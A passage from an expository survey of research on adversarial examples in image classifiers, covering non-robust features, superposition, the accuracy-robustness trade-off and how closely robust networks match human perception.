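A theory built on artificial data leaves open whether real images contain useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to test this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the definitions are:

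- A feature is **useful** if it agrees with the label on average: 𝔼[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is **robust** if it still agrees on average after the worst allowed change to each image: 𝔼[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
- A useful feature is **non-robust** if no γ of zero or more satisfies that condition, which means that an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

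In the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.97, and the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90. The worst-case change of size 0.08 lowers these to −0.97 and 0.82, so the average is non-robust and the strong feature is robust. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness before the change, so it does not penalize reliance on the non-robust feature. Robustness is defined relative to Δ, the set of allowed changes, so the same feature can be robust to one set and non-robust to another.

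#### Ordinary training on "robustified" images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues approximated such images using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they recorded the numbers in the network's last inner layer, from which it computes the class scores. They then picked a second training image at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same numbers, and gave it the first image's label. In the new dataset, the features that the robust network used could still predict the label. Other features came mostly from the randomly chosen image, so they should have been useless for predicting it.

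They then trained a new network on the adjusted images without attacks. For comparison, they built another dataset the same way from an ordinary network's features. The table gives the results on the real CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks under two l2 limits.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
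| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a substantially robust network, so the training method alone does not explain adversarial examples. The network's accuracy levelled off as the researchers increased the attack to as many as 2,500 steps. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the robust one, so the images did not simply encode one network's weights.

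The new network was still far less robust than the network that supplied the features. With the limit at 0.25, its accuracy under attack was 77% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% on new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48% on real test images. Some of its robustness was therefore specific to its training images, and it lost more because real photographs differ from rebuilt ones.

#### Training on images that look mislabelled

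The other experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of, say, a cat and used PGD to alter it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a deer. They labelled the altered picture "deer", though a person would still see a cat. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on only the altered images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

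They made two versions of the training set. In one, the wrong label was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, new networks trained on the random version classified 63.3% of the real test images correctly, and those trained on the fixed version classified 43.7% correctly. On a set of nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and fish, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

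The fixed version is the stricter test, because a network that learned what a cat looks like to a person would label real cats as deer. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with alterations computed against a robust network, the network trained on them gave the correct label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. Those alterations carried little useful information about the new label, so the network learned the visible objects instead.

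This may also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a change that reverses one of these features will affect every network that learned it. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version and found that the designs that learned most from it were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

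Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random version, because a small alteration can add a faint trace of a robust feature that agrees with the new label. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5% after training on the random version but 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed version. The fixed version therefore gives much sounder evidence for non-robust features.

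Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from a completely mislabelled dataset with unaltered images, and described the Ilyas experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the original team, saw no conflict with their own account in *Discussion and Author Responses*. For example, a moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new model trained on that label could learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true. On their view, errors can teach a new model only if they reflect features that help to predict the label.

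### Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker doesn't have to use features that generalise. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of one network, which may partly reflect real properties of the target class. If planes usually appear against the sky, for instance, the gradient towards "plane" may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer. To remove such shared clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and looked for changes that fooled the target network but left the other ten giving the correct answer:

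$$\text{attack loss} = L(\text{target network}, x', \text{wrong class}) + \text{average of } L(\text{other networks}, x', \text{correct class})$$

The attack lowers this sum while keeping the altered image x′ within the limit. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment, with these results for CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

| Attack used to alter the images | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | New network trained on the images: correct label | Same network: shifted label |
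|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new attack worked almost as well on its target as ordinary PGD, but its examples hardly ever fooled another network. A network trained on them learned only to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. The examples therefore relied on quirks of the target network, and the new network learned nothing useful from them about the classes the target had mistaken them for.

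Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no vulnerable patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But a network trained until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of only 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels. Memorising them required its answer to change sharply between nearly identical images.

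In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such cases exist and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that a network would still be vulnerable with every quirk removed, as long as it used non-robust features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, as they would expect from their explanation of transfer.

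They cited the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that a network can rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD suggest that this depends on the attack. Under the l-infinity limit, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7%. Under a large l2 limit, it gave the shifted label 27.3% of the time and the correct label 33.2%. Accuracy was well above chance in both cases, so the altered images contained useful non-robust features, but networks do not always rely on them more than on visible ones.

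Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that has the same values on all real images but different values on images very close to them. This function would count as a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset would have such features and their presence would reveal little about the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition does not exactly capture the intuitive idea, and they regard their experiments as stronger evidence than the formal framework.

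Neither side's experiments identify which patterns in a photograph are robust. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on altered versions of ImageNet photographs. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on normal photographs (71.5% compared with 75.8%), but more accurate when each object's surface texture was replaced and its outline kept (11.1% compared with 6.9%). It was also more accurate on photographs that had been filtered repeatedly to remove faint edges and keep strong ones. Both networks did very badly on the replaced textures, so the adversarially trained one had hardly learned to recognise objects by shape alone, but it depended less on fine texture. That agrees with visual evidence that robust features look more meaningful to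 people.

### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks use "feature" differently from Ilyas and colleagues. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and to these researchers a feature is a direction in the space of such lists that represents some property of the input, such as the presence of fur. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which are the numbers in its list.

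If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly changes the reading of others, an effect called interference. This does little damage on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Raising one of these by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the "dog" reading, but raising all 50 adds 0.5.

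*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked superposition to adversarial vulnerability in a small artificial network. It therefore predicted that robust networks should be less accurate, because they have to give up superposition and represent fewer features, and that they might be easier to interpret. The paper was cautious about how much superposition matters in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to attack and whether adversarial training affects superposition. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Making each feature active less often increased superposition, because the network could pack in more features, and generally made the network more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dropped in a range where features formed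 pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy network to test which features adversarial training drops. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by a fifth. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, including two at which the ordinary network kept all 100. However, the set-up almost guarantees this result. The attack's l2 limit was a tenth of the average input size. Because the strong features account for most of that size, the limit was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could have.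 The attacker could therefore reverse the weak features, as in the linear example.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the form an attack should take if it exploits interference. Their toy network sorts inputs into classes after squeezing them through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To move an input from class j to class k, the best l2 attack changes each input value in proportion to

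$$v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j),$$

where v_i is the direction that this input value activates in the inner layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attack can therefore alter values that have nothing to do with either class, provided that their directions overlap with the difference between the two.

The attacks that PGD found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give about 0. When the inner layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, superposition disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks also transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. When the input features were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between features made the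 networks arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers just before the class scores and measured how well interference between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference in the final layer can't be the whole cause. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples but not necessary. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features share its directions.

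Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's list of numbers by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. More superposition should make the reconstruction less accurate. They applied sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. With the same number of patterns allowed, the more robust versions had lower reconstruction errors. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency in vision transformers. Adding generated images to adversarial training raised robustness and lowered the reconstruction error, and then adding their alignment method did so again.

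Robust networks therefore seem easier to break down into simple parts, as *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested, but it is uncertain whether less superposition is the reason. A network that has discarded fine texture may have less to reconstruct, whether or not its remaining features overlap. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't vary it in a real network to test this.

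### The cost in clean accuracy

If robust networks give up useful features, they should be less accurate on unaltered images. Papers on robustness usually report a network's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. One of the four tasks uses CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but divides its images into 100 classes. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

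| Task and limit | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or a related design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

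The last column is the better estimate of how much robust training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have stronger designs and may have trained on far more images. The estimate is still rough, because Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same design in only 90 cases and used a related design in another 94. With exact matches only, the gap for CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, and the gaps for CIFAR-10 grow slightly, to 4.0 under the l2 limit and 7.9 under the l-infinity limit. Many robust networks also learned from millions of generated images, while the ordinary networks in the comparison generally did not, so the true loss could be larger.

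The averages also include many older networks. The ten most robust networks for CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity limit had an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network. Across all four tasks, Bunzel found only two robust networks that were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

### Is the cost inherent?

Current methods produce these gaps, but a better method might narrow or close them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in standard image datasets. They found that the closest two images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance. The usual attack limit is 0.031, so the boxes of allowed changes around the two images are far from overlapping.

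They used this separation to prove that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member. After an attack, a CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap, because its random noise makes the classes overlap. On this view, Tsipras and colleagues' theorem is correct but does not apply to these images.

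The proof is limited in practice because the classifier requires every image that belongs to each class. With only the training images, it becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour matching, and the guarantee no longer covers new photographs. The measured distances may also make the task look easier than it is, because l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single value, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one value.

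Yang and colleagues distinguish between whether a robust classifier exists and how to train one. They found that networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved its accuracy with and without attacks. They took this as evidence that the training methods are at fault.

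Better methods might not be enough, however. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concerns a family of artificial problems. In each, a perfectly robust classifier exists, but a simple learning method reaches 100% clean accuracy by reading the sign of a single input value. An attacker who can flip that sign defeats the simple classifier. The other input values also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that has a separate answer for every combination of values. With 100 two-way values there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a learner can't infer the answers for unseen combinations from the examples it has seen. Learning a robust classifier can therefore be practically impossible even when one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn.

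Ilyas and colleagues describe a more favourable case, in which many boundaries separate two classes perfectly. Ordinary training settles on a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In theory, then, the conflict between accuracy and robustness could be unavoidable, avoidable only with impractical amounts of data, or absent. Which of these applies to photographs is an open empirical question. A review of earlier work in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle and closely related to the features a model learns.

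Recent results suggest that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable, because more data and better training signals have raised clean and robust accuracy together. The best vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, using 50 million generated images and their alignment method, reached 95.1% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% under AutoAttack. The ordinary network in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues had about the same clean accuracy, though the best ordinary networks now reach 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 real training images per class, the same method reached 70.0% on clean images and 37.4% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary network reaches 96.1% on clean images.

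## How closely robust networks match human perception

People barely notice the small changes that fool an ordinary network. A network trained to ignore such changes might therefore rely on much the same things in a picture as a person does. Researchers have looked for this resemblance in networks' gradients and inner layers. They have also used robust networks to make images and asked people what they saw in them. Robust networks come closer to human perception than ordinary ones, but the match is partial, and among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones are not reliably more human-like.

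### Gradients that trace objects

The simplest test is to display the input gradient as a picture, where the largest values mark the parts of the image that most affect the network's answer. Tsipras and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes. They only scaled the gradients and clipped extreme values. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but traced edges and other visible parts of the objects for adversarially trained networks.

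The linear classifier described earlier suggests why. The gradient of its margin is its list of weights, and adversarial training sets the weights of weak features to zero, so only the strong features appear in the picture.

Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradient for many steps, running PGD with limits far above those used in training. They used an l2 size of 40 instead of 1 on Restricted ImageNet, and 4.7 instead of about 0.31 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network's adversarial examples still looked like the original photograph with noise added, but a robust network's often looked like members of another class, and blending gradually from the original to the altered image produced plausible pictures in between. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) gave this property its usual name, **perceptually aligned gradients**.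 A network has them if repeatedly changing an image to raise a class's score makes the image look more like that class to a person.

In these experiments the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues call their work on gradients exploratory. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured the match in *Adversarial Alignment*. They used maps in which people had marked the parts of objects that matter for recognising them, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. For each of 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest l2 change to the photograph that altered the network's answer. They calculated the rank correlation between that change and the human map, which is 1 if both rank the parts of the image in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

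Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally needed larger changes to fool them, but those changes matched the human maps less well. For the most accurate network, at 89.6%, the changes had an average correlation of −0.15 with the maps, compared with 0.38 for a network with 79.0% accuracy. Four adversarially trained ResNet-50s needed large changes and had moderate correlations, but attacks on them altered the background at least as much as the object. They were also relatively inaccurate on clean images. The best match came from networks that Linsley and colleagues had trained to make their gradients resemble the human maps. The search for these changes used only three PGD steps, so the sizes are useful for comparing networks but probably overstate how large a change each one can withstand.

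### Turning a network's inner description back into an image

A gradient shows what would change one answer. To find out what a network has recorded about an image, researchers examine its representation, the numbers in its last inner layer, which Ilyas and colleagues had matched to build their "robustified" training images. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the technique itself, which is called representation inversion. It begins with a starting image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searches for the change δ that minimises

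$$\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2,$$

where R(x) is the representation of x and the bars stand for straight-line distance.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the search easily found images that still looked like the starting image but had nearly the same representation as the target. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result resembled the target in its main features, whichever image the search started from. The result also resembled the target when the target came from a class absent from the training data or was a structured random pattern. The robust representation therefore held general information about images, beyond what the network needed to tell its classes apart.

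Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the starting image. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network required a change much larger than any used in its training. This measurement doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the pictures. It shows that training on a small neighbourhood around each image also affects a network's behaviour far outside that neighbourhood.

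Feature visualisation changes an image until one number in the network's representation is as large as possible. With ordinary networks, this tends to produce a meaningless pattern. Researchers therefore usually add regularisation, a penalty that steers the search towards smooth or natural-looking pictures, but the result then partly reflects the penalty. Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable patterns from robust networks without regularisation. Maximising a given number produced the same kind of pattern whether the search began from a photograph or from noise, and this pattern also appeared in the test images where that number was highest.

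### Changing what people report seeing

If large changes computed with a robust network really turn one class into another, people who know nothing about the experiment should notice. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal names. Each session also included plain circles and triangles, which the researchers used to estimate and correct for how often a participant answered at random.

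The researchers altered the images using four ResNet-50s: an ordinary one and three adversarially trained with l2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. Some changes pushed the network away from the correct class, and others pushed it towards a particular wrong one. The main tests allowed changes with an l2 size of up to 30, while the l2 distance between two ImageNet photographs of this resolution is typically about 130. A change of 30 spread evenly across the image would shift each colour value by about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. People can see a change that large, but their answers stay stable under random changes of that size.

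Changes from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With the network trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the change aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. The targeted changes worked nearly as well on arbitrary pictures from the internet (55%) and better on pure noise (70%). The changes disrupted people's answers about equally often at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

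People were still harder to mislead than the networks. Nobody can compute an attack directly on a human visual system, so to make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues tested a second network of the same kind, trained from different random weights. People needed about twice as large a change as this network to make the same share of errors. More robust training did not always bring the network closer to people, since the limit of 3 gave more effective changes than either 1 or 10.

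Human judgements are therefore much less stable than tests with random noise suggest, and a robust network can find image changes that alter them. Some of a robust network's "errors" under very large changes are also answers that people would give. Errors within the usual limits still count as errors, because a change of 30 is ten times the largest change used to train the most effective network. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that human vision becomes robust through anything like adversarial training.

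### Images that match for the network but not for people

An adversarial example shows that a network is sensitive to something people ignore. A network may also respond in the same way to images that nobody would confuse, because it ignores something that matters to people. Adversarial training does not directly penalise this second mismatch.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used **model metamers** to test how closely networks match human perception. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. To make a model metamer, the researchers recorded the numbers that a photograph produced in one layer of a network, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same numbers. They kept the result only if it matched far better than two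 unrelated images would and the network gave it the same class as the photograph. Each layer gets its input from the one before, so a close match in one layer carries through to the final answer.

If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. Two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, tested this on ten networks that had not had adversarial training. Participants saw each image briefly, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from the early layers, but for the last layers their accuracy was close to chance. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, though the networks classified them as reliably as the original photographs.

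In experiments with 20 participants each, people recognised metamers from every adversarially trained version of ResNet-50 and an older network, AlexNet, more easily than those from the ordinary version. The effect was large, with partial eta squared above 0.85 in each comparison. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation that the type of training accounts for, leaving aside the experiment's other factors. Training on random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. A smoothness penalty made the ordinary network's metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as the robust network's.

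No version produced late-layer metamers that people could fully recognise. The scores probably understate the gap, because people choosing among 16 options can guess correctly even from a badly distorted image. This result is less encouraging than representation inversion, where a robust network's images seemed to resemble their targets. Someone who clearly sees the resemblance when the target photograph is alongside may not recognise the reconstruction on its own.

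Feather and colleagues also tested whether more robust networks had more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks the correlation was 0.73, but it came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks that varied widely in robustness, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. That version smoothed its internal signals before shrinking them, while the other began with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. Something about adversarial training makes a network's metamers more recognisable, but it does not seem to be the robustness itself.

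Other networks, like people, usually could not recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Metamers from an adversarially trained version were easier for both to recognise. In general, the metamers that other networks classified well were also the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the quirks specific to one network. Nakkiran's attack, described above, had exploited similar quirks to make adversarial examples that fooled only the network they targeted.

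### Aligned gradients with little robustness

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found that aligned gradients and robustness do not always occur together, so one is not a reliable sign of the other. They trained the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with several l-infinity limits and tested it with ten-step PGD.

| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
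|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

All four adversarially trained versions, including the one trained at 1/255, had gradients that followed the objects, and large attacks on them turned cats into dogs and trucks into cars. The 1/255 version lost no clean accuracy. It failed on more than 95% of images at the standard limit of 8/255, but at 4/255 it kept about a third of its accuracy, while the ordinary network kept none. A small amount of robustness seems to be enough for gradients to look meaningful, so meaningful gradients are poor evidence that a network will withstand a standard attack.

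The visible difference also had practical effects. Aggarwal and colleagues used networks trained only on species labels to locate the bird in each photograph. An ordinary ResNet-50's box overlapped sufficiently with the correct one in 60.4% of cases. The weakest adversarial training raised this to 77.9%, and the strongest raised it to 69.9%. In another test, networks trained on photographs of house numbers had to read the handwritten digits of MNIST. Accuracy was 54.0% with ordinary training, 76.0% with adversarial training at a limit of 1/255, and 69.3% at 8/255. Training on weak random noise did almost as well as the best of these, at 74.7%, so the benefit in this test did not depend on choosing the worst changes.

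Kaur and colleagues asked whether aligned gradients come specifically from adversarial training or from robustness in general. They tested a smoothed classifier, which becomes robust by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image. The underlying network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with random noise added, without adversarial training. They changed photographs by up to 40 in l2 norm to raise the score of a chosen class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images looked like the chosen class, much as they did for an adversarially trained network.

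With noise of standard deviation 0.25, parts of the target object appeared scattered across the image, while a standard deviation of 1 tended to produce one coherent object. More noise also makes a smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate. The images had clear flaws. An attempt to generate a solar dish, for example, produced several overlapping dishes. The researchers again judged the images by eye, but the experiment rules out the idea that aligned gradients are merely a by-product of training on PGD examples.

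### Training for aligned gradients directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without using any attacked images, and then measured robustness. Their loss adds a term to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\sum_{k}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

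Here f_k(x) is the network's output for class k, and g_k(x) is a target direction that should make the image look more like that class. The extra term is zero when the two directions match. The number λ sets the weight of this term.

The difficulty is finding the target directions. A crude choice points from the image towards the average of all training images in class k. A better one uses a diffusion model that can estimate which changes make an image more likely, either in general or as a member of a given class. Bayes' rule relates these changes to the ones a classifier needs:

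$$\nabla_x \log p(k\,|\,x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,k) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Subtracting the general direction from the class-specific one leaves the change that makes class k more probable for this image. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, l2, 0.5 | Accuracy under attack, l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
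| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligning the gradients made the network substantially robust, and increasing λ made the changes more meaningful and the network more robust. But alignment reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did, and it protected much less against attacks under the l-infinity limit than training against that limit. The result also depended on the network and the target directions. For a vision transformer, class averages gave only 13.7% accuracy under the l2 attack, while the diffusion model's directions gave 61.0%.

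When Ganz and colleagues added their term to TRADES, accuracy under the l-infinity attack rose from 43.5% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy also rose. This result and those of Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that aligned gradients and robustness reinforce each other, but that a network with one won't necessarily have much of the other.

### Why robustness and aligned gradients tend to occur together

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Changing an image along this surface produces another natural-looking image, while changing it off the surface produces something like static. The researchers call a network "off-manifold robust" if its output responds much less to changes off the surface than to changes in general.

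They prove that, for very small random noise, this is the same as having a gradient that lies close to the surface. Small noise u changes the network's output f by about ∇f · u. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and the part due to off-surface noise is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part. Therefore

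$$\frac{\text{variation caused by off-surface noise}}{\text{variation caused by all the noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

If the gradient's component along the surface has length 3 and its component off the surface has length 1, off-surface noise causes one tenth of the variation. The smaller this share, the closer a step along the gradient comes to producing another natural-looking image.

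Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that the training loss also rewards correct answers on real images, which all lie on the surface. A network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell those images apart, but gains nothing from sensitivity off it. They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one with perfect knowledge of how the images arise, reflect only the parts of an image that carry information about its class. If cats and dogs are photographed against the same range of backgrounds, those gradients reflect the animal and not the background.

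To test the explanation, the researchers compared classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model. The similarity correlated with off-manifold robustness in networks trained in several ways, including adversarial training and smoothing. The researchers distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently. An optimum in the middle would fit the results of Gaziv and colleagues, whose most effective network had the intermediate training limit, and the digit experiment, where accuracy was highest at 4/255. However, the link to human perception remains a hypothesis because the measurements compare classifiers with a diffusion model, not with people.

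### The images a network confidently assigns to a class

All these tests start from particular images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to describe the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's **perceptual manifold** for that class. For CIFAR-10, this set includes every possible image that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9.

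They collected samples from this set as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise, choosing each colour value uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image a small step along the gradient that raises the probability of the class.
3. Return any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest valid value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They ran this up to a million times per class and measured how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, then

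$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\cdots}.$$

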